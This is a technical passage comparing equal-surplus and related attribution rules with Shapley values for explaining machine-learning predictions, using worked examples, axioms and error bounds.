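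These theorems seem to offer less support than Shapley's for explaining predictions, even though the mathematics is parallel. Null features are common, since with interventional values any column the model ignores is null. A dummifying feature would have to exactly cancel every interaction among the other features, and it is hard to think of a realistic example. Consistency concerns players who leave the game with their payoffs, and features don't do this.

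### Why the same coalition values cannot fix the problem

Could a different rule read the same n + 2 values and still give null features zero? With three or more features, no efficient rule can. Suppose the baseline is 200, revealing any one feature alone leaves the average at 200, and the full prediction is 212. Three different models fit these five numbers:

- The 12 comes from combining location and size, and door colour is null.
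- The 12 comes from combining location and door colour, and size is null.
- The 12 comes from combining size and door colour, and location is null.

A rule that uses only these five numbers must give the same attributions for all three models. Each feature is null in one of them, so the null-player axiom requires zero for every feature. But efficiency requires the attributions to add up to 12.

The same argument works for any larger number of features. For each feature i, take a model whose only interaction involves every feature except i. That interaction involves at least two features, so it doesn't appear in any solo effect. With only two features, just one feature other than i remains, and its solo effect would include the whole term, which is why ES can satisfy the null-player axiom in that case.

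In *ESENSC*, a revised version of their earlier paper, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to rules that also use the leave-one-out values. With four or more features, they find the same contradiction, and they avoid it by excluding games in which no feature has a solo or leave-one-out effect.

A similar exclusion would partly repair ES. Any feature with a solo effect of zero might be null, so the rule would give it zero and share the residual among the other features only. For the house, this gives 16, 11 and 0, the same as the Shapley value. The repaired rule is undefined when every solo effect is zero, but Hiraki and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice.

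The more serious problem affects features that matter only in combination. Suppose size had a solo effect of exactly zero but the prediction was still 227. Location would get all 27 and size would get nothing, although adding size to location would raise the prediction by 17. If the solo effect of size were 0.1 instead, size would count as active and its attribution would jump to 8.55.

The impossibility depends on both how many values a rule uses and which ones. Revealing the features in one fixed order takes only n + 1 values and satisfies both efficiency and the null-player axiom, but the attributions then depend on the arbitrary numbering of the features. A rule that doesn't depend on the numbering must use either all coalitions of a given size or none. With n + 2 values, it can therefore use the baseline, the full prediction, and either the n single features or the n leave-one-out coalitions.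 The leave-one-out values don't help because, when several features carry the same information, hiding any one of them changes nothing, and these features can't be distinguished from a null feature.

A rule that always ranks features by their solo effects, as ES does, can't also guarantee that null features get zero, even if it uses all 2^n values. Suppose the solo effects are 3 for location, 2 for size and 0 for door colour, which is null, and the prediction is 5 below the baseline. If door colour gets zero and the other two rank above it, both must be positive, so they can't add up to −5. Hiraki and colleagues note this conflict in general terms. The Shapley value gives −2, −3 and 0, which keeps door colour at zero but ranks it first. ES keeps the order and gives about −0.3, −1.3 and −3.3, so door colour appears to lower the price most even though it has no effect on the prediction.

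### Whether credit to null features matters

When the players are people, it can be reasonable to pay someone who contributes nothing. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, point out that the null-player axiom would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. They contrast the axiom with the philosopher John Rawls's view that the claims of the worst-off should not depend on what they produce, and with theories that base shares on need or on membership alone.

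ES is an odd way to act on these ideas, however. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues propose a weaker axiom, null player neutrality, which allows payments to null players but makes them depend only on the total that the others produce. ES fails even this axiom when there are three or more players. If location alone adds 12 and nothing else has any effect, door colour gets zero. If location and size add 12 only in combination, door colour gets 4. Casajus and Huettner observe that the rule is egalitarian only about the gains from cooperation. Someone who cared about need would have little reason to make a payment depend on whether other people earned their money separately or together.

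Hiraki and colleagues call efficiency and the null-player axiom "minimal requirements for any attribution rule", so they correct the equal-surplus approach instead of using it as it stands. Crediting an irrelevant feature could cause harm. Suppose a lender's model ignores gender, but an applicant's ES explanation shows gender adding one percentage point to the risk of default. The applicant could reasonably suspect discrimination, and nothing in the list of attributions would show that the point was only a share of the residual.

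Il Idrissi and colleagues are less strict about axioms. They argue that efficiency is the critical property for explanations and that the choice of coalition values matters more than the rule for dividing the total. But ES belongs to neither of the two families of rules they recommend, one based on weighted orders and the other on weighted shares of dividends, because both always give null features zero.

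One of their own examples also counts against giving credit to unused features. A model adds two features and ignores a third, which is correlated with the first. When they divide the variance of the model's output using conditional values, the Shapley value gives the unused feature a share of ρ²/4, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 16% of the variance. They consider this a drawback and prefer a proportional rule that gives the feature nothing, even though the Shapley value breaks no axiom here, because the third feature is not null under conditional filling-in.

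Amri-Jouidel and colleagues use ES in fairness audits as one of five efficient, symmetric and linear rules, whose results they combine by voting to identify which features contribute to unequal treatment. They suggest that voting makes the result more robust, and they cite criticism that Shapley values can themselves give too much importance to irrelevant variables. But the Shapley value is the only rule of this kind that always gives null features zero credit, so at least four of the five rules can credit a feature that has no effect. Agreement among the rules is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters.

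For many purposes, reporting the residual separately is a simple way to avoid the problem. An explanation of the house price could list 10 for location, 5 for size, 0 for door colour and 12 for combinations of features. This uses the same n + 2 coalition values and gives null features zero, but the features' attributions no longer add up to the full 27. Anyone who needs the whole total divided among the features must either accept some credit for irrelevant ones or read more coalition values.

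## When equal-surplus and Shapley attributions agree and differ

Equal-surplus and Shapley attributions begin with the same solo effects and add up to the same total. They can differ only in how they divide the interactions, and Harsanyi dividends give the exact difference for each feature.

### The exact difference

From each interaction T, ES gives every feature d(T)/n, while the Shapley value gives d(T)/|T| to the members of T only. Subtracting one rule from the other cancels the solo effects and leaves

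ES_i − Shapley_i = Σ d(T)/n over interactions without i, minus Σ d(T) × (1/|T| − 1/n) over interactions with i.

The only interaction in the house example is the 12 that location and size produce jointly. The ES attribution minus the Shapley value is −12 × (1/2 − 1/3) = −2 for both location and size, and 12/3 = 4 for door colour. For location, size and door colour, the ES attributions are 14, 9 and 4, and the Shapley values are 16, 11 and 0.

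A shorter version of the formula is often easier to use. Call the part of a feature's Shapley value that comes from interactions its interaction share. For the house, the interaction shares are 6, 6 and 0. They always add up to the residual R, so their average is R/n, and

ES_i − Shapley_i = R/n − (interaction share of i).

ES replaces each feature's interaction share with the average share. When interactions raise the prediction, ES attributes more than Shapley to features with a below-average share and less to those with an above-average share. The two rules agree on every feature exactly when all the interaction shares are equal.

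The Shapley value's equal split is arguably only a convention, but Belahcen and Mussard's alternative wouldn't give door colour any of the 12 either, because it also divides each interaction among its own members. They criticize the equal split for ignoring whether a feature sets off an interaction or only adds to it later.

If an interaction involves a of the n features, ES gives the fraction (n − a)/n of its dividend to features outside it. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, measures the gap between the ES and Shapley attributions by summing the squared differences across features. For an interaction of a features with a dividend of 1, the result is 1/a − 1/n. In the house example, two of the three features interact with a dividend of 12, so the gap is 12² × (1/2 − 1/3) = 24, which matches 2² + 2² + 4². For a given dividend, the gap is therefore largest for pairs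 and zero for an interaction among all the features.

### When the two rules agree

The simplest case is an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature. With interventional filling-in, such a model has no interactions, so both rules give each feature its solo effect, whatever the shape of each term.

However, additivity depends on the scale of the output. A logistic regression adds its terms in log-odds and then converts the sum into a probability. The two rules agree when the analyst explains the log-odds, but may disagree when the analyst explains the probability. They may also disagree on an additive model when missing features are filled in conditionally, because correlated features can then produce interactions that the model itself doesn't contain.

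The two rules also agree when the only interaction involves all the features. They therefore always agree for a model with two features, since any interaction must involve both. If a model raises its output only when all five of its conditions hold, both rules attribute a fifth of the increase to each condition.

The two methods can also agree by coincidence. Suppose a model has four features and only two interactions, one between features 1 and 2 and one between features 3 and 4, each worth 6. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally within its pair, giving each feature 3. ES adds the two interactions and splits the total of 12 equally among all four features, which also gives each feature 3. ES moves half of each pair's credit to the other pair, but these transfers cancel because the interactions are equal in size.

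A similar balance occurs in a market that Driessen and Funaki studied. Each trader owns one right or left glove, and a coalition is worth the number of pairs it can assemble. If there are as many right gloves as left ones, both rules give every trader 1/2. Dragan and colleagues point out more generally that the rules coincide if a coalition's worth, minus its members' solo worths, depends only on its size.

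Exact agreement will be rare in practice, so it is more useful to know when a feature's ES attribution will be close to its Shapley value. Hiraki and colleagues group interactions by size to analyse a related rule, and the same grouping works for ES. ES gives feature i its Shapley value if, at every size from 2 to n − 1, the sets that contain i have the same average dividend as the sets that don't. This holds even if the interactions are strong. ES is therefore least accurate for features that interact much more or much less than the others.

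### When the Shapley value lies on a line through ES

Driessen and Funaki also looked for a weaker relationship between the Shapley value and two simpler rules. One is ES. The other is the egalitarian nonseparable contribution (ENSC), which starts from the leave-one-out effects, v(N) − v(N without i), and then shares the remainder equally. The three rules are collinear if a single number p satisfies

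Shapley_i = p × ENSC_i + (1 − p) × ES_i for every feature i.

For a single interaction of t features, with t smaller than n, Dragan and colleagues show that p is 1/t. All three rules are linear, so the same p applies to any number of interactions as long as each involves t features. Solo effects don't change p, because all three rules treat them the same way. The Shapley value is therefore halfway between ES and ENSC if a model has only pairwise interactions, and a third of the way from ES to ENSC if it has only three-way interactions.

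Dragan and colleagues extend the result to what they call proportional average worth games. After subtracting the solo worths, they take the average worth of all coalitions of a given size and subtract the average for those without player i. The rules are collinear if these differences have the same proportions across players at every size from 2 to n − 1. With four players this condition is also necessary, but they give a five-player game where the rules are collinear and the condition fails.

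ES and ENSC together need only about 2n coalition values, but using them to compute the Shapley value also requires knowing p, and therefore the sizes of the interactions. Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that the saving depends on how hard the condition is to check. For a neural network, checking it could easily take more work than estimating the Shapley values.

Collinearity can also fail with as few as four players. In an example from Driessen and Funaki, traders 1 and 2 each own two right gloves, trader 3 owns one left glove and trader 4 owns two left gloves. Together they can assemble three pairs.

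| | Trader 1 | Trader 2 | Trader 3 | Trader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ENSC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |

ES and ENSC both give traders 1, 2 and 3 equal amounts, so any mixture of the two does the same. The Shapley value gives trader 3 less than traders 1 and 2, so no choice of p can reproduce its division.

### Features that matter only in combination

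In the house example, the features have fairly large solo effects, which keep ES close to the Shapley value. The gap is much wider when features have no effect alone. Suppose a model has ten yes/no features, which are independent and each "yes" half the time in the background data. The model returns 1 if exactly one of the first two features is "yes" and 0 otherwise (an exclusive-or), and it ignores the other eight.

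The average output is 0.5. Revealing that feature 1 is "yes" leaves it at 0.5, because feature 2 is still equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The same is true of feature 2, so every solo effect is zero. If feature 1 is "yes" and feature 2 is "no", revealing both raises the output to 1. The pair's dividend is therefore 0.5, and all the other dividends are zero.

The Shapley value gives 0.25 to each of the first two features and nothing to the rest. ES gives 0.05 to each of the ten, so four fifths of its credit goes to features the model doesn't use. Its attributions don't show which two features the model uses.

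In a less artificial case, the other features have an effect only when one particular feature is present. Dragan and colleagues discuss a landowner and landless labourers, where neither land nor labour produces anything alone. Suppose there are nine labourers and each adds 1 to the crop when working the land. The Shapley value gives the landowner 4.5 and each labourer 0.5, while ES gives all ten people 0.9 each.

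The contrast is sharper if any one labourer can bring in the landowner's whole crop and further labourers add nothing. With a crop worth 1, the landowner's Shapley value is 0.9, because the landowner's arrival adds the whole crop in every order except those in which the landowner comes first. Each labourer gets about 0.011. ES again gives everyone 0.1. A fraud model would behave like this if it flagged a payment only when the account was new and at least one of nine warning signs was present. If the background cases had none of these features and the payment had all ten, ES would give the new account the same attribution as each of the nine interchangeable signs.

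### Features that carry the same information

Negative interactions cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two smoke detectors goes off and ignores a third input, the day of the week. Neither detector has gone off in the background data, but both have in the case being explained. Then v(∅) = 0 and v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1. The solo effects are 1, 1 and 0, and the pair's dividend is −1 because the second detector adds nothing to the first.

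| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Day of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ES | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The solo effects count the same alarm twice, so their sum is too high by 1. ES subtracts a third of that excess from each feature, including the day of the week. A reader would conclude that the day made an alarm less likely.

The error grows with more duplicates. With ten detectors and ten ignored inputs, the solo effects add up to 10 and the residual is −9. ES gives each detector 0.55 and each ignored input −0.45, while the Shapley values are 0.1 and 0. Under ES, the ignored inputs look almost as influential as the detectors, but in the opposite direction.

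With interventional filling-in, this happens only if the detectors are substitutes in the model itself, as they are here. With conditional filling-in, correlation between the detectors is enough. Suppose a model uses only detector 1, but detector 2 always gives the same reading. Revealing either one is then as informative as revealing both, so the attributions follow the same pattern as in the table, even though the model is additive.

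### A ranking in the wrong order

ES always ranks features by their solo effects, so a strong interaction can't raise its members above a feature with even a slightly larger solo effect. Suppose a model adds 12 to its output if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and adds 1 if feature 4 is present. All four are absent in the background data and present in the case being explained.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
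|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ES | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Removing any one of the first three features would lower the output by 12, while removing feature 4 would lower it by only 1. But ES ranks feature 4 first, because it splits the 12 equally among all four features and also gives feature 4 its own 1.

By the difference formula, moving from ES to the Shapley value changes the gap between two features by the difference between their interaction shares. The order reverses if the feature with the smaller solo effect has the larger interaction share and the shares differ by more than the solo effects do. Here the solo effects differ by 1 and the interaction shares by 4, so the order reverses. In the house example, location and size have equal interaction shares, so the Shapley value ranks them the same way ES does.

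### What happens as features are added

As the number of ignored features grows, each of them gets less credit, but their combined credit increases, leaving less for the features that interact. Each feature's ES attribution approaches its solo effect, so location's approaches 10 instead of its Shapley value of 16.

The reversed ranking also persists when the model has many features it ignores. If the model with the three-way interaction had 96 additional features that it ignored, features 1, 2 and 3 would each get 0.12, the same as each ignored feature, while feature 4 would get 1.12.

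If the new features add interactions, the residual may grow as fast as n, and then even the errors for ignored features may not shrink, as happened with the ten smoke detectors.

ES treats solo effects as the Shapley value does and interactions as equal division does. To describe the effect of adding features more generally, Feys calculates which weighted mixture of those two rules comes closest to ES. Equal division's weight in that mixture is 20% with three features, 38% with four and 53% with five. The same formula gives about 93% with ten, and the weight approaches 100% as the number of features grows.

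This result depends on how Feys measures closeness, which counts every possible set of features equally. With ten features, there are 10 single features and 1,013 larger sets. The result is therefore most relevant to models in which a typical five-way interaction is about as strong as a typical single-feature effect, and probably few useful models are like that. An additive model with a thousand features still gets identical attributions from the two rules.

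### Global importance scores

Analysts often measure a feature's global importance by averaging the absolute value of its attributions over a dataset, then use these scores to decide which features to keep or investigate. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling, along with any errors from the equal-surplus rule.

Suppose we change the exclusive-or model so that it also adds 0.2 when feature 3 is "yes". The model now ignores seven of the ten features. The solo effect of feature 3 is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on its value, and the exclusive-or contributes 0.5 or −0.5. ES splits the exclusive-or's contribution equally among the ten features, adding 0.05 or −0.05 to each. The absolute attribution for feature 3 is therefore 0.15 when the two signs match and 0.05 when they don't, which averages to 0.10.

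| | ES global score | Shapley global score |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 (exclusive-or) | 0.05 each | 0.25 each |
| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Seven ignored features | 0.05 each | 0 each |

Each of the first two features has a Shapley score two and a half times that of feature 3, but an ES score half that of feature 3 and equal to those of the ignored features. An analyst who used the ES scores to drop weak features might well remove the two that most influence the output.

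The ES score of an ignored feature is always the average of |R|/n over the dataset, at least with interventional filling-in. This average is worth reporting with the scores as a baseline. A score at the baseline is not evidence that the model uses the feature or that it ignores it, as features 1 and 2 show. A feature that the model uses can even score below the baseline if its solo effects tend to have the opposite sign to the residual.

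### The residual as a warning sign

One simple way to compare the residual with the solo effects is to divide |R| by the sum of the absolute solo effects. This takes almost no extra computation, because computing ES attributions already produces both. The last column of the table gives the credit that ES moves from one feature to another, as a percentage of the total to explain.

| Example | Sum of absolute solo effects | Residual | Ratio | Credit moved |
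|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 15 | 12 | 0.8 | 15% |
| Exclusive-or, ten features | 0 | 0.5 | infinite | 80% |
| Two detectors and the day | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Three-way interaction, four features | 1 | 12 | 12 | 23% |

A high ratio means that much of the explanation is the equal share, which is the same for every feature. But the ratio is only a rough guide to the size of the error. The detectors have the lowest ratio in the table, yet ES moves a larger percentage of the credit for them than for the house. A high ratio can also be harmless, since an interaction among all the features may produce a large residual but no error.

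For a null feature, the error is exactly R/n, so a small residual R guarantees that ES gives null features little credit. A small residual does not limit the error for other features, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel in R.

One example is a model with four yes/no features that adds two exclusive-ors, one of features 1 and 2 and the other of features 3 and 4. With the same balanced background data as before, its average output is 1 and every solo effect is zero. If both exclusive-ors are true, the output is 2, the residual is 1, and both rules give each feature 0.25. If only the first is true, the output is 1 and the dividends are 0.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second. The residual is then zero, so ES gives every feature zero, but the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The size of the residual is therefore a poor warning sign in this model, because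 it is largest when the two rules agree and zero when they differ.

Looking at many predictions helps reveal interactions. The residual of this model is 1 or −1 in half of all cases, so its average absolute value is 0.5, which is large compared with solo effects of zero. This check would miss only interactions that cancel in nearly every case.

Detecting the cancellation for a single prediction requires more coalition values. When only the first exclusive-or is true, hiding either feature 1 or 2 from the full input lowers the average output by 0.5, and hiding either feature 3 or 4 raises it by 0.5. These four leave-one-out effects reveal the interactions that the solo effects and the residual do not show.

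## The leave-one-out counterpart, the average of the two, and its correction

Just as ES starts from the solo effects, the egalitarian nonseparable contribution (ENSC) starts from the leave-one-out effects. Hiraki and colleagues write it for features as

ENSC_i = [v(N) − v(N without i)] + Q/n, where Q = v(N) − v(∅) − Σ [v(N) − v(N without j)], with the sum over all n features j.

For the house, hiding location lowers the average prediction from 227 to 205, hiding size lowers it to 210, and hiding door colour changes nothing. The leave-one-out effects are 22, 17 and 0. They sum to 39, which is 12 too many, because the effects of location and size both include the full 12 that the two features produce jointly. So Q is −12, and subtracting 4 from each effect gives ENSC attributions of 18, 13 and −4.

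The name comes from cost sharing, where a player's leave-one-out effect is called their "separable" contribution. *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* describes the rule as giving all players their marginal contribution and then subtracting an equal amount from each to cover the deficit. Door colour has a marginal contribution of zero, but the rule still subtracts that amount from it. ENSC therefore breaks the null-player axiom, as ES does, but in the house example the error has the opposite sign.

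ENSC also needs n + 2 coalition values and is efficient, symmetric and linear, but it fails on different models from ES. ES gives the two features of an exclusive-or no more than it gives the features the model ignores. ENSC distinguishes the two features from the ignored ones because hiding either one changes the output. But with two smoke detectors, hiding one changes nothing, so all the leave-one-out effects are zero, and ENSC gives a third of the alarm to each detector and a third to the day of the week.

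Van den Brink and Funaki define ENSC as ES applied to the dual game, in which a coalition is worth what the full set loses when that coalition leaves. Results about ES therefore have counterparts for ENSC, including the consistency test in which a player leaves with their payoff. In the version that ENSC passes, the others can still use the departed player's contribution, but that player's payoff is subtracted from what they earn. Suppose location leaves with 18. With location still revealed, size is worth 27 − 18 = 9, door colour is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and the two together are worth 9. The two-player standard gives each their own worth plus half the remaining 8, so they get 13 and −4 again. This is arguably a more natural test for features than the one ES passes, since an analyst can settle a feature's attribution and keep the feature revealed.

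### Averaging the two rules

The average of the ES attributions (14, 9, 4) and the ENSC attributions (18, 13, −4) is (16, 11, 0), which equals the Shapley values. This average always equals the Shapley values when there are three features.

Take a model with n features whose only interaction is a pair with dividend d. ES adds d/n to every feature's attribution. Under ENSC, hiding either member of the pair removes all of d, so the sum of the leave-one-out effects counts d twice. ENSC then subtracts d/n from every feature's attribution to remove the extra d.

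| | Each member of the pair | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| ES | d/n | d/n |
| ENSC | d − d/n | −d/n |
| Average of the two | d/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | d/2 | 0 |

For a member of the pair, ES differs from the Shapley value by d/n − d/2 and ENSC by d/2 − d/n. For any other feature, the differences are d/n and −d/n. In both cases, they cancel in the average. Since all three rules are linear and treat solo effects the same way, the same holds for any number of pairs.

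For a model with only solo effects and pairwise interactions, 2n + 2 coalition values are therefore enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. With 20 features, that is 42 values instead of 1,048,576. Ensembles of depth-two decision trees, for example, have this form by design, at least with interventional filling-in, because each path to a leaf tests at most two features.

An interaction among all n features does not make the average differ from the Shapley value either, because ES and ENSC both split it equally. With three features, every interaction involves either two features or all three, so the average always equals the Shapley value. Dragan and colleagues point this out when explaining why their counterexamples need at least four players.

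The coefficients of the general formula for efficient, symmetric and linear rules lead to the same conclusion. ES puts a weight of n − 1 on the comparison between single features, and ENSC puts the same weight on the comparison between coalitions of n − 1 features. The average puts (n − 1)/2 on each. With three features, both weights are 1, as in the Shapley value. With 20 features, the average puts 9.5 on coalition sizes 1 and 19 and zero on the 17 sizes in between. The Shapley value puts 1 on every size from 1 to 19.

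Another argument for equal weights doesn't depend on the size of the interactions. Van den Brink and Funaki note that the plain average is the only self-dual mixture of ES and ENSC, meaning that it gives the same payoffs in a game and in its dual. For a model, this means that the attributions are the same whether we describe the model by what revealing features adds or by what hiding them takes away. The Shapley value is also self-dual, because reversing any order of revealing the features gives an order of hiding them.

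### Interactions of three or more features

Suppose a model has four features. The first three produce 12 only together, and the fourth is null. The solo effects are all zero, so ES gives each feature 3. The leave-one-out effects are 12, 12, 12 and 0. They sum to 36, so ENSC subtracts 6 from each.

| | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ES | 3 each | 3 |
| ENSC | 6 each | −6 |
| Average of the two | 4.5 each | −1.5 |
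| Shapley value | 4 each | 0 |

The leave-one-out effects count the dividend d of a t-way interaction t times. ENSC removes the excess by subtracting (t − 1)d/n from every feature's attribution, while ES adds d/n to every feature's attribution. The average of the two therefore gives a null feature −(t − 2)d/(2n), which is zero only if t is 2.

The average's error is half the size of the ES error for a three-way interaction, the same size for a four-way interaction, and five times as large for a twelve-way interaction, so averaging can increase the error. Dragan and colleagues' collinearity result implies that weighting ENSC by 1/t instead of 1/2 would remove the error for interactions of size t, but no single weight works for a model with interactions of different sizes.

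### The corrected average, step by step

Hiraki and colleagues correct the average by sharing the residual only among features that have shown some effect. Their name for the corrected rule is ESENSC_rev2, shortened below to ESENSC. It has four steps:

1. Find each feature's solo effect.
2. Find each feature's leave-one-out effect.
3. Average the two. We can call the result the feature's midpoint.
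4. Subtract the sum of the midpoints from v(N) − v(∅), and split the remainder equally among the active features, which are those with a nonzero solo effect, leave-one-out effect or both. Every other feature gets zero.

With a active features, the formula is

ESENSC_i = (midpoint of i) + [v(N) − v(∅) − Σ (midpoint of j)]/a if i is active, and 0 otherwise.

A null feature is never active, so the rule satisfies the null-player axiom. When every feature is active, ESENSC is simply the plain average.

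For the house, the midpoints are 16, 11 and 0. They already sum to the required 27, so they need no correction. For the three-way interaction with a null fourth feature, the midpoints are 6, 6, 6 and 0, which sum to 18, 6 more than the total of 12. Subtracting 2 from each of the three active features gives 4, 4, 4 and 0, the Shapley values.

ES did badly on several models in which features matter only in combination or carry the same information. ESENSC does much better on them:

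| Model | Features | ES | Plain average | ESENSC | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | each of the two it uses | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | each of the eight it ignores | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten smoke detectors | each detector | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | each of ten ignored inputs | −0.45 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud model | new account | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.90 |
| | each of nine warning signs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

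Averaging alone is enough for the exclusive-or, which is an interaction between two features. The ten detectors interact in groups of every size up to ten, and for them the correction matters more than the averaging.

The improvement roughly doubles the number of model runs needed for a single explanation. ESENSC uses 2n + 2 coalition values, which take (2n + 1) × m + 1 model runs with m background rows. With 30 features and 100 rows, that is 6,101 runs, compared with 3,101 for ES.

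The gap is wider when there are many predictions. Unlike a one-feature average, a leave-one-out value depends on all the other features of the house, so it must be recomputed for each house. Hiding one feature changes only one column, so the model needs to run only once for each distinct value in that column. With 20 districts, 50 sizes and 8 door colours, the leave-one-out values take at most 78 runs per house. For 10,000 houses, that is at most 780,000 runs on top of the 17,900 that ES needs.

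The limit on coalitions may also keep the model's inputs more realistic. With interventional filling-in, every input that ESENSC feeds to the model is either a real case or differs from one in a single feature. Coalitions of intermediate size combine several features of one house with several of another, and a model may predict erratically on such combinations. Changing one feature can still produce an implausible house, but this is less likely.

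### Why correcting ES alone is not enough

The repair of ES that needs less computation shares the residual only among features with a solo effect. It works for the house example but can fail badly when there is an exclusive-or. Suppose an exclusive-or of features 1 and 2 contributes 0.5 to a prediction and feature 3 contributes 0.1 on its own. Only feature 3 has a solo effect, so it receives its own 0.1 and the entire residual of 0.5.

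| | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ES corrected alone | 0 each | 0.6 |
| ENSC corrected alone | 0.33 each | −0.07 |
| Average of the two corrected rules | 0.17 each | 0.27 |
| ESENSC | 0.25 each | 0.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 each | 0.1 |

The third row shows a rule that Hiraki and colleagues also considered, which corrects ES and ENSC separately and then averages the results. They preferred ESENSC because it is defined for more games, and wrote that the two rules don't differ essentially in typical applications. In this example, however, the rules rank the features differently, because ESENSC averages first and the midpoints leave no residual that could be assigned to the wrong features.

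### Five axioms for ESENSC

Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that meets a set of five axioms, as long as at least one feature is active and the number of features isn't three. The axioms include efficiency and the null-player axiom, which the Shapley value also meets.

The third is a weak form of the differential marginality axiom. Suppose a model starts to add 3 to the price of any house with a garden. The difference between what location and size add to any coalition stays the same, so differential marginality requires the difference between their attributions to stay the same too. The economist André Casajus proved that the full axiom, together with efficiency and the null-player axiom, leads to the Shapley value. ESENSC satisfies only the weak form, which applies when the two games have the same active features and both features being compared are among them. The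 restriction is necessary because an inactive feature gets zero whatever happens to the others.

The fourth is the intermediate inessential game axiom, which requires the attributions to equal the midpoints whenever the midpoints add up to v(N) − v(∅). Hiraki and colleagues justify the midpoint as a compromise between two extreme views. A pessimist about location would credit it only with its own dividend of 10, since all of the 12 it produces jointly with size might go to size. An optimist would credit location with the 12 as well, for a total of 22. The midpoint is 16.

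This justification works well only when dividends are positive. A smoke detector that duplicates another has a solo effect of 1 and a leave-one-out effect of 0, so the solo effect becomes the optimistic estimate and the leave-one-out effect the pessimistic one. If a feature takes part in one interaction worth 12 and another worth −12, both effects can be zero, although a pessimist would expect −12 and an optimist 12.

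The fifth axiom limits how many coalition values a rule may use, whereas the other axioms express some idea of fair treatment. The attributions may depend only on the values of coalitions with 0, 1, n − 1 or n features, of which there are 2n + 2 when n is at least 3. With four features, this excludes the values of the six pairs. Efficiency already requires the baseline and the full prediction. To check whether a feature might be null, a rule must also compare the values of at least one coalition with and without it. The comparisons that need the fewest new values start from the baseline or the full prediction.

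With one or two features, the midpoints always add up to the total, so the fourth axiom alone determines the attributions. With three, the theorem is false. The fifth axiom then excludes nothing, because 2n + 2 and 2^n are both 8, and the Shapley value also meets all five axioms but can differ from ESENSC. If features 1 and 3 together are worth 6 and every other coalition is worth zero, the Shapley values are 1, −2 and 1, while ESENSC gives zero to all three. The theorem is therefore both true and nontrivial only for four or more features, so it doesn't cover the house example.

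The proof for four or more features has three steps.

First, every inactive feature must get zero. If feature i is inactive, we can change the values of the coalitions of intermediate size until adding i makes no difference to any coalition. The fifth axiom implies that these changes do not affect the attributions. Feature i is now null, so its attribution is zero. With three features there are no intermediate sizes to change, so this step fails.

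Second, if the midpoints add up to the total, the fourth axiom gives the answer.

Third, any other game can be turned into one of that kind by raising or lowering v(N) and all the values v(N without j) by the same amount. This doesn't change the leave-one-out effects, the midpoints or the set of active features. By restricted differential marginality, it doesn't change the differences between the attributions of active features either. In the example with the three-way interaction, the midpoints sum to 18 and the total is 12. Raising those five values by 6 makes the total 18, and the attributions become 6, 6, 6 and 0. The three active features therefore have equal attributions in the original game too. The fourth gets zero, so by efficiency each of the others gets 4.

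Hiraki and colleagues show that none of the five axioms follows from the rest by dropping each in turn and finding another rule that satisfies the remaining four. Without the null-player axiom, the plain average is such a rule. Without the fourth axiom, another is to divide the whole total equally among the active features. Without the information limit, a rule could share the remainder among all features that are actually not null, but identifying them may require all 2^n values.

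The theorem gives ESENSC a weaker foundation than the Shapley value has. The fourth axiom nearly states the formula for one class of games, and the fifth would appeal only to someone who can't compute more values. For that person, the theorem does show that few choices remain. Anyone who accepts the limit on computed values and the null-player axiom must give zero to every inactive feature, and can choose only how to divide the total among the active ones.

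### The exact difference from the Shapley value

When every feature is active, Harsanyi dividends give the gap between ESENSC and the Shapley value:

For feature i, ESENSC_i − Shapley_i = Σ d(T) × [(|T| − 2)/2] × (1/|T| − 1/n) − Σ d(T) × (|T| − 2)/(2n), where the first sum is over interactions T that include i and the second is over interactions that don't.

Each interaction T contributes its ES error multiplied by −(|T| − 2)/2, so pairs contribute nothing. Three-way interactions contribute half their ES error with the opposite sign. Interactions among more than four features contribute a larger error than under ES, unless they involve all n features.

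Every multiplier of d(T) in the formula is smaller than 1/2 in absolute value. For interactions with i it is below (|T| − 2)/(2|T|), and for interactions without i it is (|T| − 2)/(2n). It follows that

|ESENSC_i − Shapley_i| ≤ ½ × Σ |d(T)|, summing over interactions of 3 to n − 1 features.

Each attribution is off by at most half the total absolute size of these interactions. The largest multiplier is (n − 3)/(2n), so with four features the error is at most an eighth of that total.

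The bound is often very loose. In the four-trader glove market, whose coalition values Dragan and colleagues list, the three-way dividends are −1, −2, −1 and −1. Half their absolute sum is 2.5, and even an eighth is 0.625. ESENSC gives the first three traders 0.625 each and the fourth 1.125, while their Shapley values are about 0.67, 0.67, 0.5 and 1.17. The largest error is 0.125, because errors from different interactions partly cancel.

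When there is only one large interaction, no others can offset it. Suppose 99 of 100 features jointly produce 12, and the last feature has a tiny effect of its own. ESENSC gives that last feature about −5.8, which is close in size to the limit of 6.

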